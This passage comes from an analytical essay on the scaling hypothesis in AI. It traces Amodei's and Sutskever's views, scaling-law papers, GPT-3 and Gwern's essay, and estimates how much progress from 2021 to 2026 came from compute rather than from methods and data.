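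Amodei illustrated the third item with OpenAI's first two GPT language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a collection of books, and the model didn't generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei recalled giving GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression that nobody had trained it to do.

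The dates he gave for the document are inconsistent. He told Patel that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have had the idea in 2017 and written it down the following year, or he may have been thinking of when work on GPT-1 began, which he also placed in 2017. The document apparently remains unpublished, so outsiders can't check its date or wording.

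Amodei was also less certain than the name of the document suggests. He recalled that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019", he thought it was a "50/50 thing", though much more likely than anyone else believed. He did not say exactly what had a 50% chance. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he dated the discovery to 2019 and 2020, when he said models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. He added that he couldn't overemphasise how unlikely the idea had seemed.

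These recollections fit together most easily if the document was a conjecture and the measurements of 2019 were the first evidence that convinced him to take it so seriously. The 50% is somewhat credible, because the head of a company built on scaling would have more reason to exaggerate his early confidence than to understate it. If 50% was his probability for the scaling hypothesis, he could have held it without believing in a short timeline. Combined with the first set of invented figures from the previous section, it gives a 42.5% chance of AGI within 20 years.

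### "The Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first tried programming in what experts knew. This approach helped for a while, but then lost to search or learning on much faster computers. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy building in their own understanding, which often works better in the short term.

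Amodei told Patel that Sutton's argument was basically the same as his own. They agree that building knowledge in by hand is a poor use of effort, but Sutton was giving advice about which kind of method to develop. He didn't claim that the necessary methods already existed, and he gave no date for AGI. Someone could accept the whole essay and still think AI needs a better learning algorithm, and Sutton himself has since argued roughly this about language models.

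His examples are also all successes of general methods, so they don't show how often such methods fail when given more compute. Many of the successful methods used some human design. AlphaGo's first version learned from human games, and image networks apply the same filters across the whole picture because their designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in it.

### Measuring the effect of scale

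Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, supplied the kind of evidence that Sutskever's email lacked. They worked at the Chinese company Baidu, and trained networks on fractions of large datasets, roughly doubling the amount of data each time and looking for the best network size at each step. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-card time. In all four areas they tested, the error followed a power law:

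error = a × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, a is a constant for the task, and β is a negative number that determines how quickly the error falls. Ten times as much data always multiplies the error by 10^β.

| Task | β | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | −0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting characters | −0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
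| Classifying images (first guess) | −0.309 | 51% |

At these values of β, halving the error takes about 9 times as much data for images but about 39,000 times as much for predicting words, so language looked like the least promising place to rely on scale.

Better network designs lowered the whole curve without changing β. For example, two quite different recurrent networks improved at almost the same rate as the data grew. A better training procedure reduced the error in predicting characters by about 5% at every size. At that slope, achieving the same reduction with data alone would have taken about 1.7 times as much. This supports the view that methods and scale can partly replace each other, though Hestness and colleagues had tested only variations on the methods of the time. They wrote that progress in network design often depends on "unreliable epiphany", and recommended increasing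 data and computation as a safer way to make progress.

They also cited a speech-recognition result by Amodei and others at Baidu, in which the error of a network with 68 million parameters followed a power law as the training data grew. Amodei had therefore seen such a curve before he joined OpenAI, which makes his account of an early hunch more believable.

Hestness and his colleagues mainly measured the effect of data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that nobody had yet quantified how error changes with model size, and set out to predict error from model size and data together.

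In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added training compute. Amodei was one of the ten authors. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters to predict web text, and measured the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The perplexity that Shakirov used in 2016 is e raised to the power of the loss. For a model of the best size with enough data, they found

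L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and C₀ is about 3.1 × 10⁸. For a run of 1 petaflop/s-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, or a perplexity of about 14.3. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. The loss therefore falls to 2.37 at 10 petaflop/s-days, a perplexity of about 10.7, and to 2.11 at 100. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

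The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Within broad limits, the shape of the transformer made little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide a larger budget. With ten times as much compute, they recommended a model about five times as large and only twice as much data. (DeepMind researchers revised this advice in 2022, in favour of much more data.)

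The formula helped with planning because a laboratory could fit it to the results of cheap training runs and estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. Earlier supporters of neural networks could only promise that a bigger computer would help.

### GPT-3

OpenAI tested the trend on a much larger model that May. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. Training it took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. They found that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with only a slight departure.

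OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, a chip introduced in 2017. By a rough calculation, 5,000 of them running at a third of their top speed could have done the work in about 17 days. Sutskever had asked for that many graphics cards in a July 2017 email, but his budget of less than $3,000 per card was too small for V100s. The hardware for GPT-3 therefore existed when he wrote the email, and GPT-3 did not need the tenfold yearly improvement he expected. OpenAI still needed more money, a great deal of engineering, and a reason to spend so much on predicting text.

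GPT-3's most striking result was few-shot learning. A user could put a few examples of a new task in the model's input and ask it to continue the pattern, without retraining it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 86.4% right after seeing examples, compared with a previous record of 68.0%. Critics had recently cited that test as evidence of diminishing returns from larger models.

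GPT-3 still did little better than chance at some tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues also noticed that it had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. They wrote that scaling pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits" and would probably need another approach alongside it, and they suggested learning from human preferences, reinforcement learning, and training on images. Amodei and Sutskever both co-wrote the paper, so even in 2020 OpenAI's leading supporters of scaling weren't publicly defending the run-it-larger version. However, the methods the paper suggested already existed, so they fit the same-algorithms version.

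Other researchers disagreed about what GPT-3 showed. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion whose participants found it remarkable that simply using a larger model and more data had produced such abilities. Several expected the trend to continue. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) had argued that more data alone would not produce a model that understands words as people do, and used GPT-3 as a test case. It praised the model's flexibility but suggested that training on more text, filtered less carefully, might even weaken the model's grasp of a fact, because the text would contain more contradictions.

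### Why a scaling law does not predict AGI

A scaling law predicts the average error of a larger model of the same kind, on similar data, if nothing else becomes a bottleneck. Its more general form is

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used, because some of what people write is unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such scaling laws as local empirical models, because the slope can change from one range or kind of experiment to another.

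Kaplan and his colleagues knew that their formula would eventually fail. The amount of training data they recommended grew so slowly with compute that the loss they predicted would at some point fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3 had used more than a third of that compute.

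Even if the formula held indefinitely, it would not give a date for AGI, because the average loss does not determine which tasks a model can do. In the essay discussed below, Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which a woman named Janelle eats ice cream "because he likes sweet things". The wrong pronoun is obvious to a reader, but learning to avoid such mistakes lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Ability can also improve sharply while the loss falls smoothly, and OpenAI could not have predicted GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic from the loss formula. A version with 13 billion parameters could add two-digit numbers only about half the time, while the full model almost always got them right.

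One way to connect loss with AGI is to ask when a model will predict text as well as a person. Gwern took human performance to be about 0.7 bits per character, and argued that a model that predicted every text as well as people do would have to understand what they understand. But average loss is a poor test of this, because GPT-3's scaling formula already gives a lower loss than Gwern's human figure. The formula gives about 1.73 nats (2.5 bits) per token, or about 0.58 bits per character at 4.3 characters per token, the average in the data Kaplan and colleagues used.

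The comparison is rough because the texts and methods differed. But in 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people directly and found them worse at predicting the next token than even small language models. A model can gain this advantage by predicting spelling, names and common phrases well, while still failing on the rare passages that require reasoning. GPT-3 could therefore match people on average loss and still get the question about cheese wrong.

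To predict when AGI will arrive, forecasters also need to estimate the loss at which the important abilities appear and how long it will take to reach that loss. Kaplan and colleagues left the link between loss and performance on useful tasks to later research. Cotra's use of the brain as a reference point was one attempt to fill this gap.

### Gwern's essay

Gwern wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essay that spread the name, in response to GPT-3. He combined the scaling curves with a broader claim, that intelligence is simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. On this view, a network first learns superficial patterns because they are easy, and learns more general rules only when it has too much varied data for those patterns to be enough. For example, it might memorise a few sums, but with enough sums, learning addition becomes simpler.

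Gwern admitted GPT-3 had surprised him. He had thought other large models of the time showed the scaling curves starting to bend, and that further scaling might be hard to justify at about 100 billion parameters. He also listed ways the argument might have failed. The necessary text might not exist, the models might need to be impossibly large, or they might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. He thought GPT-3 had made these outcomes less likely, though he knew of nobody who could predict a larger model's abilities.

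Gwern exaggerated the improvement in one of his calculations. He wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about 25%. His point that GPT-3 had important new abilities still stands, but the smaller fall makes the loss an even less direct guide to them.

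Gwern thought DeepMind held only the weak version of the hypothesis and valued compute mainly as a tool for finding the right algorithms. That description may have been fair to DeepMind in 2020, but it also fits Sutskever's July 2017 email quite well. Gwern also named Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber (a pioneer of recurrent networks), Sutskever, Legg and Amodei among the people who could have predicted the rise of deep learning in 2010. Amodei was still working on a doctorate in biophysics that year, and Legg had written only months earlier that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

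Gwern doubted that GPT-3 would start a race, because he thought Google and DeepMind had the money and computers to compete but lacked the conviction. On 26 October 2020, about five months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, he noted that no other model had come close to its size. By the end of 2021, rivals had begun to catch up. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a language model with 530 billion parameters in October, and DeepMind announced one with 280 billion in December.

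## How much of the progress from 2021 to 2026 came from scale

Between 2021 and 2026, developers kept using more computing power for their language models, but they also changed how they trained the models and how the models worked on a problem. By central estimates, roughly half of the progress came from extra compute and the rest from better methods and data. That split is very uncertain and may be partly artificial, because the most important new methods seem to have helped mainly at large scale.

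### Six additions since 2016

Besides being larger, the leading systems of 2026 have at least six things that the text predictors of 2016 lacked. Such an addition counts against a version of the scaling claim if that version excludes it and nobody could reach AGI without it.

| Addition | What it does | Version it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets each word draw directly on all earlier words, and handles a whole passage at once during training | Run it larger |
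| Pre-training on broad text | Trains the network to predict text from much of the web before any specialised training | None |
| Training on human feedback | A second network learns which answers people prefer, and the model then learns to score well with it | Run it larger |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The model tries maths or coding problems, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely | Run it larger |
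| Long reasoning at run time | The model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers | Run it larger, read strictly |
| Tool use | The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input | Run it larger, read strictly |

All the training stages in the table still use gradient descent, so none contradicts the same-algorithms version or the two weaker ones. Several of the ideas were also old. Training a network by rewarding successful attempts goes back at least to 1992, and AlphaGo used it. Christiano, Legg and Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper on training deep networks with human preferences.

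The same-algorithms version is still defensible partly because it is vague: it allows for engineering and tuning, but nobody in 2016 specified how much. A critic could fairly say that someone with the chips of 2026 and only the papers of 2016 would still have had to invent several things.

Nobody built these systems just by enlarging a text predictor from 2016, so the run-it-larger version of the scaling hypothesis does not describe what happened. Its defenders can still reply, as Gwern did about recurrent networks, that the older methods would have reached the same results with more compute. Researchers have since estimated part of the extra compute needed.

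### Separating compute from everything else

The usual tool is effective compute, which Crox also used to check Cotra's forecast. It is physical training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, which triples if developers can match an old model's performance with a third of its compute. Outsiders can estimate physical compute from the chips and training time, but they have to infer the efficiency factor from improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. The factor therefore includes better data, along with anything else that researchers left out or measured badly.

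Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recounts, they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year. Their 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to yearly gains between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold. An earlier study of image recognition had found a halving every 9 months.

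Physical compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Since the two factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms. If efficiency improves a-fold a year, then

share due to compute = ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln a)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share due to physical compute |
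|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 100% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 47% |
| 20-fold | 100-fold | 35% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 29% |

The sixfold row comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Individual benchmarks are poor for measuring long trends because models often get nearly everything right within a year or two. So Ho's group combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. They assumed that

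score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

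A higher b means that a model is more capable for the same compute. The estimate of k came from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average across three such families of LLaMA models was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the same capability needed about 6 times less compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, so b accounts for a little over half of the rise. The remaining 0.25 or so would take about 4.5 times more compute each year, close to the growth that other researchers have measured directly. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but the estimate depends heavily on k. Using one LLaMA family gives a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, and using another gives a 20-fold gain. The full range runs from 1, which would mean that better methods contributed nothing,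 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the family with the highest figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Their estimate rises to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40, if they track the most compute-efficient models instead of the most capable ones. Estimates of "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls, reach 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers. Progress at the frontier, which is what matters for when AGI first arrives, can therefore be much slower than the catch-up rate.

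*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress to compute, methods shared across the field and methods particular to one developer. It found that compute was the dominant factor at the frontier. But the sizes of many commercial models in its data are outside estimates, and its main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding ten of them reduced the estimated role of scale in frontier progress, though scale remained the largest factor.

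### Methods that work better at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that new methods often help small and large models by different amounts, although an efficiency factor of 3 or 6 suggests that they help both equally. They started from the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 estimate implied, and tried to find the innovations responsible.

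In small models, the improvements studied accounted for less than a hundredth of the gain in efficiency. Most changes, such as a better optimiser or a new way of normalising the network's outputs, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes tested, including the move from recurrent networks to transformers, reduced it by a factor of about 8 when combined, although multiplying their separately measured savings gives almost 22. Published estimates for changes not included in these tests, such as better data, brought the total to about 76.

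In experiments across a range of model sizes, recurrent networks needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to about 10²² FLOP, a typical large training run in 2023, gives a factor of 352. Training on more data for a given model size, as DeepMind recommended in 2022, gives another factor of 3.7, and all the other changes give 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,400. The transformer and the change in data account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale.

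OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. A recurrent network that needed 350 times as much compute would have cost at least $35 billion, which nobody would have paid in 2023. Fivefold yearly growth in compute would make up a factor of 350 in under four years, but the recurrent network's disadvantage also grows with scale, so it would keep falling further behind. The version of Gwern's conjecture in which recurrent networks only needed to be larger could therefore be true in principle, but such networks would be far too expensive for it to matter.

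The result also conflicts with a 2017 finding by Hestness and his colleagues that better designs didn't change how fast error fell with more data, though they tested only designs that predate the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found almost no change in slope between an early transformer and a modern one. Most new designs seem to give a fixed saving, though an occasional one saves more as models grow.

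The weight this result deserves depends on its extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach's group extended the trend about a million-fold in compute. They may also have tuned the recurrent networks less well than a laboratory that depended on them would have. Their total is still 6.5 times short of the 2024 estimate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, attributes efficiency gains mostly to many small improvements instead of a few breakthroughs. The report cites earlier research for this, while Gundlach's group measured the improvements one by one, so the group's experiments are probably the better evidence, at least up to 2023.

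If gains depend on scale, it isn't clear whether to credit them to scale or to method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, which amounts to

capability = T × min(A, T)

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which they achieve nothing without more compute. A researcher in such a world could truthfully say that ideas were essential, while a colleague could say the same of compute. The 2016 survey's answers about hardware and algorithms fit this picture.

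The same paper offers another explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, the pattern since 2017 would reflect what the field chose to work on. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that help at a fixed size, and progress might slow less than the pattern suggests.

### Better data as scale or as method

Data quality may be responsible for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in open models with improvements in open datasets and found that the data mattered more. The models went from GPT-2's design to OLMo 2, which added several years of better optimisers, normalisation and other changes. The datasets went from about 9 billion tokens of the kind of text GPT-2 had learned from to much larger collections filtered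 with trained classifiers. Patel and Han describe the conclusion that most progress between 2019 and 2024 was data engineering as a "naive interpretation", and their experiment begins with GPT-2, so it can't measure the gain from inventing the transformer.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study from November, gives a smaller example. It cites tests in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens from each of three datasets. Their average scores on ten tasks were 53.2, 57.0 and 60.1. This 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the change in network design that the study tested.

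Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress compute doesn't explain, because most of it comes from better data. Amodei's list of what counts as scaling includes the quantity and quality of data, so a cleaner dataset is a gain from scaling by his definition but a gain in efficiency by Epoch AI's method. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement in this section and still disagree about whether scale accounts for 50% or 80% of the progress.

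### Reinforcement learning and reasoning since 2024

The 2024 estimate and Gundlach's experiments both stop at 2023, before the first widely used reasoning models. OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length, in September 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that reasoning models improved performance about as much as ten times more pre-training compute would, though each answer takes more compute to produce.

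The overall trend also sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. They suggest reasoning models as the likely cause, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the change in their fitted line comes several months before o1 was released, and their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

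These gains came from a new combination of methods, which developers then scaled as well. Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of compute because the model produces many long attempts and learns relatively little from each. It also needs "environments", practice tasks with a way of scoring the result. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites the data company Scale AI, which reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new projects for model training involved such environments. The paper predicts that new methods will follow an S-shaped path, with slow early progress, a rapid middle period and smaller gains once developers have used up the best opportunities. Forecasts extrapolated from the middle period will be too optimistic unless another method takes over.

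### What models could do by 2026

Several measures show large improvements by 2026, though all of them have limits.

| Measure | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | GPT-4 (2023) scores 126, GPT-5 (2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (2026) 167 | One number hides differences between skills, and the benchmarks favour maths and reasoning |
| METR's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's time) that a model completes half the time | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks |
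| Mathematics | One unreleased OpenAI model produced hundreds of manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs | OpenAI warned that the unchecked results could contain errors |
| Software projects | AI helped to rewrite Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, in another programming language in under two weeks | It is a single case, and the original program showed what the new one had to do |
| Activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier | It counts changes without measuring their value, and people made some of them |

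The index figures come from Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), and the time horizon comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). Genewein and colleagues list the mathematics and the Bun project among recent achievements, and *From Grind to Grasp* gives the GitHub figure. Ho's group developed the method used for the index, and the group's own scale predicted METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85).

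None of these results shows how much of the progress came from compute. But they are evidence against many critics' 2016 prediction that methods of this general kind would stall on programming and abstract reasoning. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because mathematics and code are unusually easy to check and therefore to train on.

### Amodei, Sutskever and the critics of scaling

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei said he still held the hypothesis he had formed in 2017. He saw reinforcement learning as another case of it. Performance on mathematics contests rises by roughly the same amount each time the length of this training doubles, and he said Anthropic sees the same pattern on many other tasks. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center", up from the 50% he recalled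 giving in 2019.

He conceded that it is puzzling that models need so much more text than people do. He answered that a network starts from random weights, while a person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so training has to provide some of what people get from evolution as well as what they learn in a lifetime. He guessed that the puzzle probably doesn't matter. He still had doubts about work that nobody can check quickly, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

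Sutskever had reached a different conclusion by 25 November 2025, when he spoke to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought research was now the priority again, "just with big computers". He didn't believe a hundred times more scale would transform everything, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a worse career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours.

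Sutskever's answer to the point about evolution is the strongest part of his case. LeCun has observed that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever accepted that evolution might explain this, because good vision and movement helped our ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively little data, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning than AI models do. He allowed that neurons might do more computing than researchers think, in which case scale would explain part of the difference.

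This is close to what he told Musk in February 2016, but it fits badly with his 2017 view that the largest experiment a team can run limits what it can discover. In 2025 he pointed out that "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used no more than 64 graphics cards for any one experiment. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with much more compute. Gundlach's results support Patel, since a design whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

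Sutskever has also changed how he divides history into ages. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes him telling Reuters in November 2024 that "the 2010s were the age of scaling", but he later called the same decade an age of research. He made the earlier comment while explaining that gains from larger pre-training runs had levelled off. After the 2025 interview, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Both he and Amodei have a commercial interest in their positions. Amodei's company depends on very large training runs, while Sutskever's, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals, and needs ideas to matter more than budgets.

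Sutton and LeCun think developers are scaling the wrong thing. Patel put a version of Sutton's objection to Amodei, warning that it might not be exactly Sutton's view. The objection was that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and specially built environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) applied this to timelines, arguing that if a machine that learns on the job like a person is only a few years away, it makes little sense to train so many separate skills into today's models.

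Amodei replied that the environments are not meant to cover every skill. He expects training on a broad range of tasks to generalise, as training on varied text did for GPT-2. Researchers could test this by training a model in many environments and measuring how much it improves at kinds of work it was not trained on. If that improvement stays small as environments are added, Sutton's objection becomes much stronger. LeCun has a more basic objection. He considers language models the wrong starting point and wants machines to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data.

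### The AAAI poll

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 researchers for a report on the future of the field. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the sample was 67% academic and 53% North American, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19% came from companies. Academics rarely work with the largest models, which may make them less impressed by scaling, but they also have less to gain from promoting it. The report came out in March 2025, before most of the results in the table above. Its panel of 24 researchers listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and episodic memory, some of which LeCun had named in 2016.

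The question's phrase "current approaches" covers more than language models, but it doesn't make clear whether adding a new training stage still counts as scaling them up. Someone who accepts the same-algorithms version of the scaling hypothesis could answer "unlikely" if they took the question to be only about running the same system at a larger scale. The question also doesn't specify a date or a limit on compute.

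People can doubt that scale is enough without holding long timelines. Sutskever told Patel that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out", but in the same interview he expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.
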